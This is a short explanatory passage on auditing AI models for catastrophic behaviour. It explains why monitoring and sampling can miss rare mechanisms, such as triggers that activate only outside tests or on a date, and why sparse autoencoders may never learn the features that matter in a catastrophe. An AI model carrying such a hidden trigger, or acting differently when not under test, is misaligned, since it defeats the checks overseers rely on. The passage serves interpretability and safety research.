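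Even an audit that needs an explanation may not need one that people can follow. A computer could carry out a long heuristic estimate, and the no-coincidence conjecture requires only that an explanation be checkable.

These arguments are weaker for catastrophic behavior. Monitoring detects harm only after it has happened, which is too late if even one failure is unacceptable. Sampling also can't rule out a trigger that the auditor hasn't thought of, or one that works only outside of tests. To predict what a model will do in 2032, an auditor would need to know whether and how any part of the network responds to the date.

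An explanation of a model's usual behavior might not reveal a mechanism that rarely activates but could cause a catastrophe. The Alignment Research Center points out that sparse autoencoders are trained on data that is unlikely to include catastrophic inputs, so they may never learn the features that matter in a catastrophe. Because a mechanism that almost never activates has almost no effect on average performance, researchers who judge an explanation by how well it reproduces that performance could mistake the mechanism for noise and leave it out.

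A claim about every input therefore requires an argument that also covers the unexplained part. No one can run a large model on every input, so the argument has to be short compared with the number of inputs, though it could still be far too long for a person to read.
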